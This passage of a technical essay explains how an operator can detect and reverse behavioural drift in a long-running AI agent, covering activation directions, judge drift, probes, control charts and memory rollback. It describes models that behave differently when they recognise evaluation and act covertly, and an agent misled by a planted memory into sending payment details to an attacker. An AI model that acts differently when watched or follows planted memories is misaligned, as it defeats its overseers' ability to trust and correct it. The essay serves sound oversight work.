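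Researchers usually find such a direction by subtracting one average from another, as for the Assistant Axis. For flattery, the direction is:

d = (a₁ − a₀) / |a₁ − a₀|

Here a₁ is the average activation over flattering answers, and a₀ is the average over plain ones. The division gives d a length of 1.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) finds seven trait directions in a model before further training and measures the model against the same seven at each later stage, so the baseline doesn't move. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), training examples that moved a Qwen model further along an "evil" direction also led it to express that trait more strongly afterwards.

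Both results concern training, but an operator could use the same directions to check whether an ordinary OpenClaw agent's notes and feed were making the model more flattering as it wrote. As with activation capping, the operator would need to run an open-weight model. After a model upgrade, they would have to find the directions again and could not directly compare positions from the two models.

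### Tests of drift detectors

*Nautilus Compass* is a detector for agents whose activations can't be accessed. Wang, who works for the company that makes it, wrote short descriptions of good and bad working habits and compared the embeddings of these descriptions with those of users' requests to a coding agent. A request closer to the bad habits triggers a warning.

Wang measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad request scores worse than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would give 0.5. On 100 invented requests, the AUC was 0.51 when the descriptions were maxims such as "verify before claiming done". It rose to 0.79 after Wang rewrote them as concrete actions in the first person, and eventually to 0.92. The last step used examples that the detector had got wrong in the same test, so 0.92 overstates its accuracy. The paper's summary gives an AUC of 0.83 for a separate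 set of real requests, but the section on that set has only a note that the results will come later.

The detector would be of little use for Tern anyway, because it scores what the user writes rather than what the agent does. Every heartbeat starts with the same message, so Tern would get the same score each time, even if its posts had changed a lot. Wang's advice on wording may still apply. For comparison with posts, "I publish the roof reading without looking at the second sensor" is probably a better description than "be accurate".

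*Agent Drift* (2026) proposes a stability index for groups of agents that work together and warns that drift could affect nearly half of long-running agents. That figure and a projected 42% fall in task success both come from a simulation, so neither shows how often deployed agents drift. Zhao and Zhao tested installed agents with files that lasted between conversations, but they compared separate agents rather than following one for months.

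The best-tested detectors monitor the judge, the language model that scores a product's output. In *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026), a fall in the scores could mean that either the product or the judge has changed. To find out which, the method has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of items that people have already graded. The product cannot affect these items, so a new gap between the judge's scores and the human grades must come from the judge. If this gap triggers an alarm before or soon after the main alarm on the product's scores, the method reports that the judge changed.

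Yitao Li's method identified a switch from one Gemini model to another as a judge change in all 60 runs. A stricter scoring prompt was harder to identify because it also affected the main measurement, but the method attributed it correctly in 110 of 120 runs.

### Judges that change

Operators need such a check because a new judge can change scores substantially. According to *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), replacing a judge of student essays with a newer version from the same family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. Rescoring 20 fixed essays detected four of five such shifts. In Zhao and Zhao's study, Claude Opus 5 scored the same answers 12.5 percentage points lower on average than GPT-6 Astra did. If Tern's operator changed judges halfway through the year, a difference of that size could easily hide drift or look like it.

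*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing a new judge on fixed examples before using it. If its scores are all higher or lower than the old judge's by a similar amount, the operator can correct for the difference. If it ranks the examples differently, the operator has to rescore the old posts with the new judge. If it can't tell good examples from bad ones, the operator shouldn't use it.

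Human judges' standards also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models. They used only pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. An operator who has used better models for a year might therefore reread Tern's posts and think Tern has declined when only the operator's standards have changed.

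Two results from Chen and colleagues suggest a remedy. In 2024, the share of decisive votes that went to the stronger model in a pair showed no trend, even though absolute verdicts shifted. And when they estimated each month's general harshness from votes on other unchanged models and corrected for it, the average trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Tern's operator could mix posts from the first month with new ones, hide the dates, and have the judge choose the more sensational post in each pair.

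### Probes that an agent recognises

An agent may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how this could make test results a poor guide to behaviour in normal use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs so often referred to being tested.

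It is less clear how much recognising an evaluation changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing remarks about being evaluated in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which such remarks had at most a small effect on answers.

If Tern recognises tests at a constant rate, it might look more careful in every batch of probes than it really is, but that alone would not create a trend. Upgrading to a model that recognises tests more often could create a false trend or hide a real decline. The operator can compare how often the agent mentions being tested in probes and in ordinary sessions, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does for safety tests and real traffic. Similar rates are reassuring but not conclusive, since a model can recognise a test without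 mentioning it.

A probe should also look like normal work. *ContextEcho* introduced its questions by telling the model to set the coding task aside, which makes them easy for the model to spot. The sensor task can come in an ordinary heartbeat, with the usual opening message and a realistic feed. If the agent checks carefully in probes but the logs of its real posts show a decline in checking, the operator should trust the logs.

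### Many measures and approved changes

If 20 independent charts each give a false alarm every 737 days on average, an operator will see one about every 37 days and will soon start ignoring them. It is better to choose a few main measures in advance, perhaps one each for topic, tone, self-description and conduct, and use the rest only to investigate alarms.

Raising the alarm level from 8 to 10 also reduces false alarms. According to the SAS tables, a single chart at level 10 gives a false alarm every 2,072 days on average, and four independent charts together give one about every 518 days. The average time to detect a shift of half a standard deviation rises only from 29 days to 37.

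Repeating an ordinary significance test every day produces many false alarms, because the test's error rate applies to a single look at the data and each further look adds another chance of error. When Yitao Li applied a test with a 5% error rate each time a new score arrived, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the series in which nothing had changed.

Yitao Li's method works like a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bets start with one unit of money, and if the claim is true, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. An operator who treats 20 units as the alarm threshold can therefore check as often as they like without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5%. Tracking four measures in both directions takes eight such tests, so keeping the overall risk at 5% raises the threshold for each to 160 units. This limit on false alarms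 holds for the whole period of monitoring, whereas a cumulative-sum chart will give a false alarm if it runs long enough.

Approved changes also cause alarms. If the operator asks Tern for livelier posts, its tone score should rise. In Zhao and Zhao's scheme, an authorised update creates a new version of the contract, while a request from someone without authority does not. The operator can run the probes just before and after the edit, record the difference as an intended change, and start a new baseline for tone. The baseline for checking readings should stay the same, because nobody approved a change to that behaviour.

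New baselines can hide slow change. An operator might approve ten small edits, each reasonable compared with the version before it, and end up with an agent they would never have approved in one step. Tallam calls this compositional drift. Comparing the current agent with the first version every few months, as well as with the latest approved one, would reveal it.

### After an alarm

An alarm may be false, but it is a reason to investigate. Pausing public posts during the investigation does little harm. The operator should also stop the heartbeats and the background memory process, because otherwise the agent will keep writing notes. Before repairing anything, the operator should save the current files, conversation and logs, which may be the only evidence of what happened.

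On the cumulative-sum chart, the last day on which S was zero is a rough starting date for the change. The estimated shift, in standard deviations, is 0.25 plus S divided by the number of days since then. If Tern's chart reached 8.2 after 27 days above zero, the estimate would be 0.25 + 8.2/27, or about 0.55 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 4 points, Tern's clickbait score would have risen by about 2.2 points.

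The operator can then check the log around that date for upgrades, edits and changes to the site, and have the judge rescore its fixed examples. If the daily fresh copy has also changed, Tern's notes are unlikely to be the main cause. If only Tern has changed, its files, its memory and the replies it received are worth checking more closely.

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can help find the responsible note. The researchers restore an agent to its state just before an action, rewrite one stored memory to remove the suspect part, and let the agent continue. They compare this run with one in which the memory is intact, and repeat the pair several times because the agent's choices vary. In one example, an airline-booking agent sent the payment details to an attacker because of a routine-looking memory, while the most suspicious-looking of its five memories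 was harmless.

Pan and colleagues built the method for planted or misleading memories and did not test it on audience feedback. The method could also miss a change with two causes. If Tern has saved both "Records get votes" and "Fast posts do better", it may keep rushing its posts after the operator removes only one of the notes, so the operator should also try removing related notes together.

If the change is unwanted, the operator restores the persona file and the memory together, because old notes left in memory can preserve much of the change. Both copies should date from before the estimated start of the shift, since files from the day before the alarm may already contain it. Detection can take more than a month, so the operator needs to keep several months of copies.

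*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 offered any form of rollback. It also distinguishes restoring an agent's internal state from undoing its actions in the world. Restoring Tern's notes won't remove a false temperature record that other agents have already quoted, so the operator may have to publish a correction.

Before Tern posts again, a copy of the restored version should pass the original probes, including the sensor task. The operator can then restart the chart at 4, half the alarm level, instead of at 0, so that it signals sooner if the repair has failed. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that, for a similar chart that detects changes in both directions, this head start cut the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.4, while the average time between false alarms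 fell only from 465 to 430.
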